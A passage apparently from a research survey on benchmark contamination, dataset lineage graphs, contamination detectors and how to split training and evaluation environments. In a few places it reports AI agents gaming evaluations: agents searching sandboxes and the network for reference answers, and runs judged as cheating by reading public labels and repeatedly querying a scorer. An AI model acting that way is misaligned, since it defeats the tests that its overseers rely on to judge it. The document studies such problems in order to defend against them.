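| Semantic evolution | A model rewords or extends it | Rarely |
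| Synthetic generation | A model uses it as the seed for a new question and answer | Rarely |

These steps can form long chains. The leading mathematics datasets in *OpenDataArena* have an average depth of 5.18 generations, and one of them, OmniThought-0528, has a depth of 11. A test question can therefore be reworded as it passes through several datasets, and the text-overlap screens that most developers use will then miss it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, acknowledges that its own scan will not find paraphrased or translated benchmark items.

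Reworded benchmark questions can still contaminate training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on questions equivalent in content to a benchmark's but worded differently. Scores also rose on held-out questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. At realistic levels of contamination, reworded questions could raise these held-out scores about as much as exact copies did. Questions that were only similar in topic had no such effect, so general practice with the subject does not explain the gain.

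### What survives when a dataset is copied

Suppose a parent dataset contains all 500 questions of a benchmark, and the compilers of a child dataset take a random 30% of the parent. The child will contain 150 of the test questions on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. If the compilers then have a language model reword four-fifths of the examples, a search for the original text will find about 30 of the 150. Rewording does not change the recorded link between parent and child, however many questions it affects.

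More generally, let *n* be the number of test questions at the start, sᵢ the share of examples that compilers keep at step *i*, and wᵢ the share of those that they reword. After *k* steps, the expected number of surviving questions is

n × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ,

while a text search can expect to find only

n × s₁(1 − w₁) × s₂(1 − w₂) × … × sₖ(1 − wₖ).

Even a small sample usually carries over some test questions. If the child takes only 1% of the parent, the chance that it includes at least one of the 500 questions is still above 99%. A child that draws 30% from each of two parents, both containing these questions, will include about 255 different ones, because each question has a 51% chance of coming from at least one parent.

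This assumes that the compilers sample without regard to the benchmark. If they remove the benchmark's questions before sampling, the link remains, but the expected number of test questions in the child dataset falls to nearly zero. A link is therefore a reason to search the child for test questions, but it doesn't prove that any are there.

### How *Tracing the Roots* builds its graph

Dataset compilers describe their sources in papers, blog posts and web pages, without a standard format. Li and colleagues use language-model agents to read this material. They started with a queue of 83 popular datasets in mathematics, code, science and general conversation. For each one, the system confirms that the dataset exists on Hugging Face and records its release date as the earlier of the upload date and the date of any accompanying paper.

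An agent running on GPT-5.1 then reads the dataset's description page and looks for links to papers, code repositories and blog posts. Other agents, running on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, fetch these documents and remove parts that contain no information about sources, such as blocks of code.

Next, several GPT-5.1 agents decide which of the datasets named in the documents the compilers actually used. This is harder than it sounds, since a paper about a training dataset also names the benchmarks that its authors tested on and the rival datasets that they compared with theirs. If an agent mistook one of those benchmarks for a source, it would create a false report of contamination. For each source it accepts, the agent writes a record with four parts,

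⟨S, R, C, E⟩,

where S is the source, R the relation (one of the five methods in the table), C the agent's confidence and E the passage that supports the claim.

Finally, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro merges duplicate records and matches informal names to exact Hugging Face identifiers. It deletes any link whose source is newer than the dataset supposedly made from it, and any low-confidence link that lacks verifiable evidence. Each remaining source joins the queue and goes through the same steps. The search stops at datasets that have no known sources or date from before 2020. From the 83 starting points, the search produced a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links.

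Li and colleagues do not report what share of these links is correct, or how many real links the agents missed. People review only the records in which the agents had low confidence, so a mistake made with high confidence can stay in the graph. When a description is vague, the agents infer the relation or fall back on "direct inclusion", the relation most likely to carry test questions over word for word. *OpenDataArena*, which used an earlier version of the method, reports 435 sources for one dataset, although its whole graph has only 411 datasets, so it presumably counted some sources more than once.

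Small error rates matter on long routes. One route in the paper, from the benchmark TheoremQA to OmniThought-0528, has six links. If each link had an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole route would be right only about 74% of the time. Experts could measure the error rate by tracing a random sample of datasets by hand and comparing their results with the graph.

### Which test questions reached later datasets

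After building the graph, Li and colleagues searched the datasets along contaminated routes for exact copies of test questions. They found questions from five benchmarks: Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics), TheoremQA (problems that require a theorem), SciBench (college science), LiveCodeBench (programming) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The table shows some of these routes.

| Benchmark | Questions | Copies in an early dataset | Copies in datasets derived from it |
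|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 4,406 | Big-Math-RL-Verified: 2,554 | Caco-1.3M: 1,672 |
| TheoremQA | 799 | Open-Platypus: 564 | OpenHermes-2.5: 498, then AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled: 371 |
| SciBench | 690 | Open-Platypus: 526 | OpenHermes-2.5: 456 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 101 | DeepCoder-Preview: 89 | AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled: 45 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | UltraFeedback: 811 | None listed |

The paper reports 19 affected datasets, but its detailed results list 19 dataset-benchmark pairs covering 15 different datasets. AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, for example, appears three times.

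The most striking case is Caco-1.3M, for which the paper reports 37.95% contamination, meaning that 37.95% of Omni-MATH's questions appear in Caco. If each of those 1,672 questions appears once among Caco's approximately 1.3 million examples, they make up only about 0.13% of the dataset. *K2-Horizon* instead reports the share of training documents affected by matches, which was at most 0.026% for any of its types of training data. The two kinds of percentage are not comparable, because a very small share of the training data can still contain much of a benchmark.

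The recorded lineage connects Omni-MATH to Caco through Big-Math-RL-Verified and through DeepScaleR-Preview, which contains 3,502 Omni-MATH questions. Caco's compilers did not add Omni-MATH directly, so someone who checked only Caco's own list of sources would not have found a benchmark there.

*OpenDataArena* had already found the links from Omni-MATH to Big-Math-RL-Verified and from LiveCodeBench to DeepCoder-Preview. The platform also uses both benchmarks to rank datasets. In its ranking with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled came first in mathematics, with a gain of 37.7 points, and third in code, with a gain of 18.5. *OpenDataArena* attributes these results to the breadth of the dataset's sources, but by Li and colleagues' count the dataset contains 1,275 Omni-MATH questions and 45 from LiveCodeBench.

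As a rough upper limit, if the copies helped only on the copied questions, they could add 29 points on Omni-MATH, or about three points to an equally weighted average of the platform's nine mathematics benchmarks, which would leave most of the mathematics gain intact. In code, the platform uses only four benchmarks, so the limit is about 11 of the 18.5 points if it tests on the same 101 LiveCodeBench problems. The true effects are probably well below these limits, since a model won't remember every answer and could have solved some of the problems anyway, but they could still be large enough to change a dataset's rank.

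The counts also show gaps in the graph. Both recorded routes from Omni-MATH to Fast-Math-R1-SFT pass through Light-R1-SFTData, which contains 122 of the questions, yet Fast-Math-R1-SFT contains 214. At least 92 of those either came by a route missing from the graph or were in Light-R1-SFTData in a form that the exact search didn't catch. Olympiad problems circulate widely, so someone compiling a dataset may also have taken some from the original competitions without using Omni-MATH.

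Li and colleagues argue that a graph can still trace contamination when rewording causes a text search to miss it. The argument is sound, but they don't test it, because they counted only exact copies. Six more datasets, including LIMO and DeepMath-103K, have a recorded route from a benchmark but no count of copied questions. Their compilers may have removed the test questions, or rewording may have hidden them. Finding out would require comparing the questions by meaning, which the graph makes practical by narrowing the search to a few pairs of dataset and benchmark.

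A maintainer can also follow the graph's arrows forwards, from a contaminated dataset to those derived from it, to list the datasets that need checking. If the maintainers of Open-Platypus deleted the TheoremQA questions, OpenHermes-2.5 and AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled would still contain their copies.

### Looking for contamination in a finished model

Without a record of the training data, an outsider can only look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. Most detectors assume that a model is more confident about questions it trained on than about unseen ones. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) tested ten detectors on models that reason at length before answering. The researchers trained the models on half the questions from each of six benchmarks, then checked whether the detectors could tell the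 two halves apart.

Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen training question above a randomly chosen unseen one. A perfect detector scores 100% and guessing scores 50%. When a Qwen model had just been fine-tuned on the test questions, with answers from a stronger model, the best detector averaged 89%. A simpler detector that uses only the model's confidence averaged 75%. After a short period of ordinary reinforcement learning on other questions, these averages fell to 80% and 61%, and the confidence-based detectors approached 50% as training continued.

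Much of the benefit of fine-tuning on the test questions remained after reinforcement learning. The Qwen model fine-tuned on those questions scored 8.8 points higher than one fine-tuned on clean data, and still scored 5.0 points higher after both had the same reinforcement learning. For a Llama model, the gap fell from 7.4 points to 6.3.

In a second experiment, the team contaminated models that could already reason well, as the last step of their training. Average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points, depending on the model, but the strongest earlier detector now averaged only 59%. The models had also become more confident on the unseen half of each benchmark, so the two halves looked alike. This fits Spiesberger and colleagues' finding that gains from contamination spread to other questions in the same benchmark.

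A negative result from a contamination detector is weak evidence that a model is clean, particularly if the model had reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, as most reasoning models do. Wang and colleagues propose that developers release more intermediate checkpoints so that outsiders can test a model before signs of contamination fade. A record of the training data doesn't fade, but it depends on the developer's honesty, whereas outsiders can run a detector without the developer's cooperation.

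### When the contaminated ancestor is the base model

A developer can train on a clean dataset and still end up with a contaminated model if the base model's training data included the benchmark. Several groups had found that reinforcement learning improved the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5 models even when the rewards were random or wrong, while the same training did little or nothing for Llama models. If correct rewards were unnecessary, researchers would have to revise much of what they believed about reinforcement learning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) traced the Qwen2.5 gains to benchmark problems already in the base models' training data.

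Wu and colleagues gave each model the first 60% of a problem's text and checked whether it reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The two AIME rows are a small but useful check. Their problems come from the same American school competition and share a style, but the 2025 problems appeared after Qwen2.5. Skill at guessing how a competition problem continues would have helped with both sets.

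Random rewards can bring out such memories because of how GRPO, the training method described in the section on graders, limits each update. In this case, it limits the change in a token's probability to within 20% of its previous value. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability and so never restricts an increase, while a token at 0.5 is limited in both directions, at 0.4 and 0.6. Random updates therefore tend to favour tokens that already have a high probability, which on a memorised problem are the tokens of the memorised answer.

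Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems with random numbers and operations, which could not have been in any training data. On problems with five and ten steps, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards gave unstable and at most marginal gains, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. The team concludes that contamination, not Qwen's greater mathematical ability, explains the earlier results.

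The evidence that Qwen2.5 had memorised MATH-500 is strong. The conclusion about rewards is a little less certain, because the clean test is not just newer than MATH-500 but also different in kind. Its problems are long calculations with decimal answers, and exact answers were so rare that the team had to give partial credit for near misses. Some of the improvement on MATH-500 also came from the model learning the chat format, which had lowered its scores before training. Training and testing on newly written competition problems would better isolate the effect of contamination.

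The case matters for any study that compares a model's scores before and after training, because what the base model remembers of a benchmark may not cancel out. Here reinforcement learning apparently made the model better at retrieving what it remembered. The error e in S = A + e grew even though the random rewards carried no information about the answers. Nearly all the training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey of grader errors used Qwen models, so some of those studies' conclusions may need checking with other model families and newer problems.

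The graph in *Tracing the Roots* has only datasets as nodes, so it would not show this route. A complete graph would also include models, linking MATH-500 to the web text that quotes it, that text to Qwen2.5, and Qwen2.5 to every model fine-tuned from it and every dataset whose answers it generated.

### What a lineage graph can miss or overstate

Most of the records needed to build a lineage graph don't exist. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% name a base model in their metadata and 7.1% name any training dataset. More than 90% of these models had never received a "like", so the figures mostly describe obscure uploads, and popular models may be better documented.

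The ancestry of datasets is even harder to trace. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) covered 2,406 datasets and found no chain of dataset collections deeper than two levels. *OpenDataArena*'s agents, which read papers and web pages, found chains up to 11 levels deep. The two studies looked at different datasets, but the contrast suggests that a graph built from metadata alone would miss much of the ancestry. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even the agents can't recover a source that a dataset's creators forgot or chose not to mention. The agents also can't trace the private datasets of closed laboratories, which would have to keep such graphs themselves.

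A link can also suggest contamination where none exists. Compilers in Li and colleagues' graph reused the school mathematics set GSM8K 14 times. GSM8K has a training part, which anyone may use, and a test part. A link to the whole dataset doesn't show which part a compiler took. *K2-Horizon* avoids this mistake in its text scan by counting only matches with the test part. Versions matter too, because LiveCodeBench changes over time and a dataset may contain problems from one version but not another. A useful link therefore has to name the part and the version.

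A correct link to the test questions doesn't establish that a score is inflated, because the effect depends on how the developer used the questions. When Wang and colleagues included test questions without answers in a short period of reinforcement learning, they found no significant increase in scores. The Qwen model averaged 39.7% with the questions and 40.5% without them. Fine-tuning on the same questions with worked answers had produced the 8.8-point gap. Of two models that descend from the same contaminated dataset, therefore, only one may have an inflated score.

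To measure the inflation, a developer can train a second copy of the model without the inherited questions and compare the two scores. This is expensive for a large model. A cheaper method is to compare the model's score on the inherited questions with its score on the rest of the benchmark. Because the inherited questions may be easier, the developer also measures this gap in a model known to be clean. But if contamination also raises scores on the other questions, as it did in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, this method will understate the effect.

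## Separate pipelines for training and evaluation environments

A dataset's lineage graph traces questions and answers, but an agent's environment also includes a harness, a verifier and sometimes a simulated user, each with its own history. To keep an evaluation independent of training, a developer has to know the history of each component and assign related environments either all to training or all to evaluation. This requires fuller records than most systems keep and a different way of dividing tasks.

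### What existing systems record

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent writes verifiers for tasks that have none. The system gathers the material the agent may see and computes a content hash of every input, so anyone with the files can later check what went into a verifier. The agent must not see the official verdicts used to evaluate its verifiers. The team enforced this in the code instead of relying on instructions. The code that generates verifiers never imports the code that scores them, so the verdicts cannot reach the agent.

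Veritas also records part of each verifier's lineage. The agent can consult a library of 19,603 rules about what policy requires in fields such as finance and airline service. Each rule has an identifier and a record of its source task, and the agent adds the identifier to any check that uses the rule. These records show an overlap between the library and τ²-bench, which the team also uses to test Veritas. The library includes 77 rules from τ²-bench's airline tasks and 698 titles of its banking policy documents. The airline rules come from tasks outside the test but in the same domain.

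*EvoX* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework called Contrast to compare six agent harnesses. Contrast computes each task's identity from its content. Before using a task, Contrast confirms that the reference solution passes and that the untouched task fails. These results apply only to that exact version, so an edited task needs checking again even if it keeps its name. Contrast also records the version of each harness. The two task checks would miss some lax verifiers, such as the Pillow test from Liu and colleagues' study that accepted a wrong fix.

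In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict what short programs print. The training system stores a manifest with each dataset that names the tasks and sources behind every record. Each finished model comes with a list of the programs it trained on, and a separate program, the examiner, compares that list with the exam. In three of four training runs in an early series of experiments, the model wrote programs identical to exam questions, although it had never seen the exam. The examiner has since excluded such matches from the score.

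Other systems mainly record versions:

- *Minari* (2026) describes a library of recorded attempts for training. Each dataset can include the specification of the environment that produced it, the required software packages and a separate environment for evaluation.
- *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) gives exact versions for two of the verifiers it uses, Dafny and Nagini, because the verifier defines the reward.
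- *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) labels each of its 169 environments by the origin of its evidence, and the build fails if a label is invalid.
- The Environments Hub, which *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes, distributes environments as versioned packages for both training and evaluation.

General advice on reproducibility is similar. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, tells researchers to record the code commit, the environment and simulator versions, the random seeds and the evaluation scripts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends identifying an environment's software by a content hash and publishing its version beside every leaderboard score. Such records let someone repeat an experiment, but they don't show whether two environments are related.

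NVIDIA's *NeMo Gym*, a library for both evaluation and training, has a catalogue that lists each environment's licence, configuration and dataset, and marks whether training and validation data exist. The science benchmark GPQA Diamond has a tick under "Train". Someone who later tests a model on GPQA Diamond needs to know whether that model trained on it, but the catalogue has no column for an environment's past uses or for what it was derived from.

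The record below combines fields from these systems with others that the earlier cases show to be necessary. None of the systems is described as storing all of these fields.

| Field | What to store | Closest existing record |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | A code computed from the task files and starting state | Veritas and Contrast |
| Source and commit | The repository, document or app, and its exact version | Schröder's manifest |
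| Task generator | The program or model that wrote the task, with its version, prompt and seed | Partial: the textbook's list includes seeds and code versions |
| Harness version | The software and its settings | Contrast |
| Simulated-user model | The model, its version and its private instructions | None described |
| Verifier code and its ancestor | A hash of the code, and the template, benchmark or model it came from | Partial: Veritas traces some checks to source tasks |
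| Grader family | The grader's developer, base model and any models whose answers it learned from | None described, though Schröder's system bars models from grading their own output |
| Every past use | Each training run, choice between models and published score | Partial: Schröder's lists of training programs |

Unlike the others, the last field keeps growing after the environment is finished, so it has to be a separate log that refers to the environment by its hash. Vendors cannot maintain this log without their customers' help.

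### How to split related tasks

Suppose tasks A and B come from the same repository, while B and C use the same checking program. A and C share nothing directly. But if A goes into training and C into evaluation, B will have a relative on the other side wherever it goes. All three therefore belong together, and a developer can find such groups as follows:

1. List every task and, from its lineage record, every ancestor that could give training an advantage, such as a repository, a verifier template or a simulated company.
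2. Link each task to its ancestors.
3. Start at any task and follow the links until they lead to nothing new. All the tasks reached form one group. Repeat with the remaining tasks.
4. Assign whole groups at random to training or evaluation until the evaluation side is large enough.
5. Put anything later derived from a group on the same side as that group.

The developer has to decide which ancestors count. Nearly every coding task depends on Linux, for example, so counting it would put nearly all of them in one group. For text, Schröder's system counts only runs of eight words that occur in at most six texts, because more common runs are probably boilerplate. It puts two texts in the same group if they share at least eight different runs of this kind. It then holds out whole groups, usually about a tenth of the material and never more than a quarter. For tasks built from repositories, the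 system reserves whole families of material for evaluation before it generates any tasks. It chooses them by a fixed hash, so a family stays in either training or evaluation when new tasks are generated from it later.

The program-prediction exam did not have this protection. The examiner removed only questions that matched a training program exactly or differed from one only in comments and spacing. In a later exam, the median question had a Jaccard similarity of 0.54 to its nearest training program, so many questions probably had close relatives in training.

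Strict splitting can be expensive. Consider 1,000 tasks spread evenly over 50 repositories and 8 verifier templates. Each combination has 2.5 tasks on average, and every repository is linked to every template, so the algorithm finds a single group of 1,000 and cannot split it. The developer has to break the links by leaving some tasks out. If the developer holds out 10 repositories and 2 templates, the tasks divide like this:

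| | 6 training templates | 2 held-out templates |
|---|---|---|
| 40 training repositories | 600 tasks for training | 200 discarded |
| 10 held-out repositories | 150 discarded | 50 tasks for evaluation |

In general, holding out a share *r* of the repositories and a share *t* of the templates leaves

(1 − r)(1 − t) of the tasks for training and rt for evaluation.

Here *r* is 0.2 and *t* is 0.25, so training gets 60% of the tasks and evaluation gets 5%. The other 35% are lost because they have one parent on each side. Each additional part that the developer separates increases the loss. If the tasks were also spread evenly over four simulated users and the developer held out one of them, only 450 training tasks and 12 or 13 evaluation tasks would remain.

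A 50-task test is imprecise. If a model passes half the tasks, its score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, or more if tasks from the same repository tend to succeed or fail together. The 350 discarded tasks can still help with diagnosis if they stay out of training. Of these, 150 combine new repositories with familiar templates, and 200 combine familiar repositories with new templates. Comparing the gains on these two groups with the gain on the 50 test tasks would help show whether shared repositories or shared templates raise scores, if the developer also has scores from before training.

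If all 1,000 tasks share one verifier template, no clean split exists, because holding out the template would leave nothing to train on. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a real environment like this, where an agent diagnoses faulty training jobs for AI models. One deterministic grader scores all of its tasks, which comprise 1,200 for training, 236 for testing and 241 labelled out-of-distribution. An early version leaked answers through data attached to the prompts, and a simple keyword search got a perfect score. After the developer fixed the leak, the same search scored 0.296. If the leak had remained, it might have inflated the out-of-distribution score along with the others.

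The loss is smaller when an environment collection has many different verifiers. *RLVE* (2025) uses 400 environments, including multiplication, sorting and shortest-path problems, and excludes 50 of them, an eighth of the collection, from all its training sets. But the split is by environment, so a held-out problem could still be closely related to one in training, as division is to multiplication.

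Sharing a verifier also does less harm if the verifier is very unlikely to be wrong. Schröder's training data and exam both take their answers from the same Lua interpreter, the program that runs Lua code. The task is to predict what that interpreter prints, so its output is correct by definition, unlike the result of a rubric grader or a set of unit tests.

### One platform for building, training and evaluation

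Training and evaluation environments can run on the same computers. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek builds environments, trains agents and evaluates them. One unit of the platform runs about 3 million isolated environments, called sandboxes, on a typical day. Agents also build environments there by installing the software and preparing the task in a sandbox, which the platform then saves so that other agents can start from it.

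The builder of an environment may leave the reference answer in it. DeepSeek therefore gives builders and the agents that later attempt the tasks separate accounts, and removes leftover data before saving an environment. Agents had also searched for answers both inside the sandboxes and elsewhere on the network, so DeepSeek uses access rules to limit which files, internal channels and websites they can reach during attempts. The paper's experiments measure the platform's speed and memory use but don't test these precautions, so it is unclear how much leakage they prevent.

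These measures protect answers, but they do not make the verifiers independent. An internal platform checks the quality of environments that agents have built, then exports them for both training and evaluation. If the building agents tend to write lax checks, the same weakness could appear in both. The platform already tracks every environment, so it would be a good place to enforce a split, by assigning each environment to training or evaluation at the start and refusing to export it for the other use. Huang and colleagues do not say whether it does this.

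*OpenFinGym* (2026), a set of financial prediction tasks, has a similar gap. It keeps the test labels outside the agent's sandbox and scores each submission in a separate process. But that process can score submissions for both training and evaluation, so any scoring error affects both.

### How choosing models wears out a test

A verifier can influence a model without supplying a reward. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, scores them with a separate set of evaluation verifiers and keeps the best. The developer didn't use the scores to update any weights, but selecting on them favours versions that benefit from the verifiers' mistakes.

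In the earlier notation S = A + e, suppose that ability A and error e vary independently between versions and follow normal distributions with variances σ_A² and σ_e². The expected share of the winner's lead over the average version that is due to error is

σ_e² / (σ_A² + σ_e²).

If ability and error are independent, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 points, error accounts for 16/25, or 64%, of the variance in scores. Part of the error is luck with particular tasks, which testing on new tasks of the same kind would expose. The rest may come from a consistent flaw in the verifiers, such as accepting incomplete answers, which would also affect scores on new tasks. To detect that flaw, the developer needs new verifiers as well as new tasks.

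*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) explains why reuse of held-out data is hard to correct for. A score on held-out data is a fair estimate if the model was chosen without reference to those data. If a developer fixes the list of models before testing, a standard correction can allow for the number of attempts. But developers usually look at one result before deciding what to try next, so later models depend on earlier test results.

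One of their arguments counts the information that a test has given out. If the results so far amount to *k* yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories, and so at most 2ᵏ models that the developer might test next. If each would get a misleading score with a probability of at most β, the chance that the next model gets one is at most

2ᵏβ.

This gives little protection with the 50 evaluation tasks in the example. By a standard bound, the probability that a score on 50 independent tasks is off by more than 20 percentage points is at most 3.7%. After five yes-or-no answers, that limit is 32 times as high, which is over 100% and so guarantees nothing. With 1,000 independent tasks, the limit for an error of more than 10 points is still below 0.001% after ten answers. These are worst cases, and a 50-task test will usually stay reliable for longer, but a strict split that leaves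 few evaluation tasks also limits how often they can be reused.

Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, a method that releases less information. The developer submits a measurement, such as a model's success rate, and the method compares its value on the training data with its value on the held-out data. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they are close. Otherwise the developer receives the held-out value with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. The number of measurements the developer can check grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the developer does not overfit too often.

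This method would be hard to apply to the split described above. Its guarantee assumes independent samples from one source, but agent tasks come in related groups. After a strict split, training and evaluation tasks also have different repositories and verifiers, so their scores may differ for legitimate reasons, and those differences may quickly use up the budget. The main limitation is that the method protects only against fitting a particular sample of tasks. If a verifier accepts the same wrong solution on every task, the score can match the average over all possible tasks of that kind and still be too high.

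Prasad and colleagues give an extreme example of fitting the sample. In their third task, the labels are coin flips, so no method can beat 50% on new data. In runs that judges labelled as cheating, accuracy was a median of 25 points higher on the public test than on the hidden one, compared with 0.5 points in the other runs. The agents could both read the public labels and query the scoring program repeatedly, so repeated queries may not explain the whole gap.

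Schröder's experiments give a more ambiguous result. Across four series, each new design came after the last one had been scored on the same 889-question exam. Schröder then had the examiner create a fresh 2,340-question exam. The model's accuracy on it was 8.3% before training and 8.7%, 13.8% and 16.7% after each of three rounds. The first round's gain, which had looked large on the old exam, almost vanished on the new one.

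Reuse does not explain that difference. Schröder had built the old exam from questions that the untrained model got wrong, so almost any change in the model's answers could only raise the score. The third round added an average of 5.7 points on the old exam and 2.9 on the fresh one. Repeated use of the old exam may account for some of this 2.8-point gap, but so could the way its questions were selected.

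### Rotation, private tests and outside evaluators

A developer can keep a held-out set reliable for longer by using a different one for everyday decisions and saving the first for the end. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) does this with agents that look for ways to gain administrator rights on a Linux computer. The agents train on generated scenarios. A second generated set, with entirely separate values for items such as file paths, is used to choose the reward, settings and model version, and the fixed benchmark is used only for the final evaluation. Memorised values don't help the agents on the second set, but its scenarios are still similar in kind to the training scenarios because both sets come from the same families of generators.

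*Veritas* tried 32 rounds of changes to its system and kept four, mostly based on their results on validation tasks. It later tested the system on two benchmarks that had played no part in the design. On a scale where 1 is full agreement with the official verdicts and 0 is chance, the system beat the best rival by 0.08 and 0.07 on these benchmarks, compared with 0.06 and 0.03 on the two used for tuning. These results show no sign that tuning inflated the system's lead, although the new benchmarks had only 33 and 39 tasks.

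Rotation replaces a test before repeated use makes its scores unreliable. It has to replace the verifiers too, as IFBench did with its new constraint types, because new tasks scored by old verifiers would keep the old verifiers' errors. Schröder's new exam, for instance, included the templates of the old one. Rotation also makes scores harder to compare over time, so the developer needs to run some older models on both the old and the new test. Retired tasks can then be used for training, which recovers some of the data set aside for testing.

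Keeping a test private prevents developers from training on it directly, which is why the NIST programme and ARC-AGI-3 both restrict access. But every score a private test returns still reveals something about it. Two measures would each limit what is revealed and help a test stay useful for longer. *OpenFinGym* limits how often an agent can submit answers, which makes the hidden labels harder to work out. Schröder's examiner returns only totals, without showing which questions a model answered correctly.

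An outside evaluator can go further by writing its own tasks and verifiers and giving the developer only a final result. In the bias formula for graders, this should lower *f*, the chance that the evaluation accepts the same wrong answers as training did. But *f* won't fall if the evaluator buys environments from the developer's supplier or uses a grader from the same family, so an outside evaluator needs lineage records too. Running the evaluator as a separate program does not make it independent in this sense, and Schröder acknowledges that the same people operate the examiner and the training system.

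### Has anyone measured the effect?

The best evidence for separate verifiers comes from tasks with a single answer, such as the medical questions in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, which a second panel graded. None of the studies discussed here has measured how a fully separate verifier population affects agents' scores.

The closest result is in *Trace2World*, where Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built simulated versions of 50 phone apps from 1,570 recordings of people using the real apps, and trained agents in 40 of them. A simulated app can run without errors and still behave differently from the original. For example, tapping a button to disable quick payment in one real app opens a confirmation. A version the team built with a rival method disabled quick payment immediately, and passed a test that checked only the final setting.

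Wang and colleagues compared two ways of catching such faults. In their main method, a checker replays each recorded task in the simulated app and compares the information shown, the intermediate effects and the final state with the recording. The checker has no access to the builder's model of the app or the verifier that came with it. In the alternative, called self-validation, the builder's side checks its own work.

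| Who checks the simulated apps | Recorded tasks reproduced correctly | Share of simulated training gains kept on real phones |
|---|---|---|
| An independent checker | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| The builder's side | 79.1% | 54.7% |

At these rates, a 10-point gain in the simulator would mean a gain of 9.4 points on a real phone with independent checking, but only 5.5 with self-validation. This difference, which the test on real phones exposed, is good evidence that the people or programs that build environments should not be the only ones to check them. The comparison does not measure the effect of separating training verifiers from evaluation verifiers, because one evaluator supplied both the reward and the score on held-out apps.

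### Costs, secrecy and trust

The most obvious objection is cost. At the prices Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted, the 350 discarded tasks in the example would have cost between $70,000 and $700,000, and new verifiers and outside evaluators add to this. The expense is easier to justify if a laboratory uses the score to decide whether a model is safe to release. A shared verifier with a stated limitation may be good enough for a small team that only wants to compare two training methods.

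The loss of training data, 400 of the 1,000 tasks in the example, may matter more to developers than the money. A developer could measure the gain with a model trained on the remaining 600 tasks, then train the released model on all 1,000. The published score would then apply to the training method rather than the released model, so the developer would have to disclose this and test the released model on something else. Planning the split before building the environments costs less, because the team can write evaluation tasks only for held-out repositories and templates and has no mixed tasks to discard.

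Keeping a benchmark private can also hide its faults from outsiders. Engineers could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them, but a private benchmark may have just as many. Schröder did not release the fresh exam or the program that generated it, so readers cannot check whether its questions are fair. A developer can publish a hash of a private test when running the evaluation and release the test after retiring it, which lets readers confirm that the developer didn't change it. Until the release, readers have to rely on an outside auditor.

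Outsiders may be unable to verify even complete records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that research agents are typically released with their weights and training data but without a version of the reward that others can rerun. In the comparison of harnesses with Contrast, the winning harness came from the team that built the framework, and it led by 0.3 percentage points, or about two of the 691 results counted. The planned comparison had 792 results, so outsiders would need the records of excluded runs to judge whether the exclusions affected the ranking.

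Technical safeguards solve only part of this problem. Schröder's examiner signs its results with a secret key, which stops the training system from forging them, but readers don't have the key, so they cannot check the signatures. A public-key signature would let anyone confirm who issued a result. However, neither a signature nor a hash would reveal a training run that the developer left out of the log. An auditor could find such an omission by comparing a random sample of training jobs against the log, but would need access to the developer's computing records.
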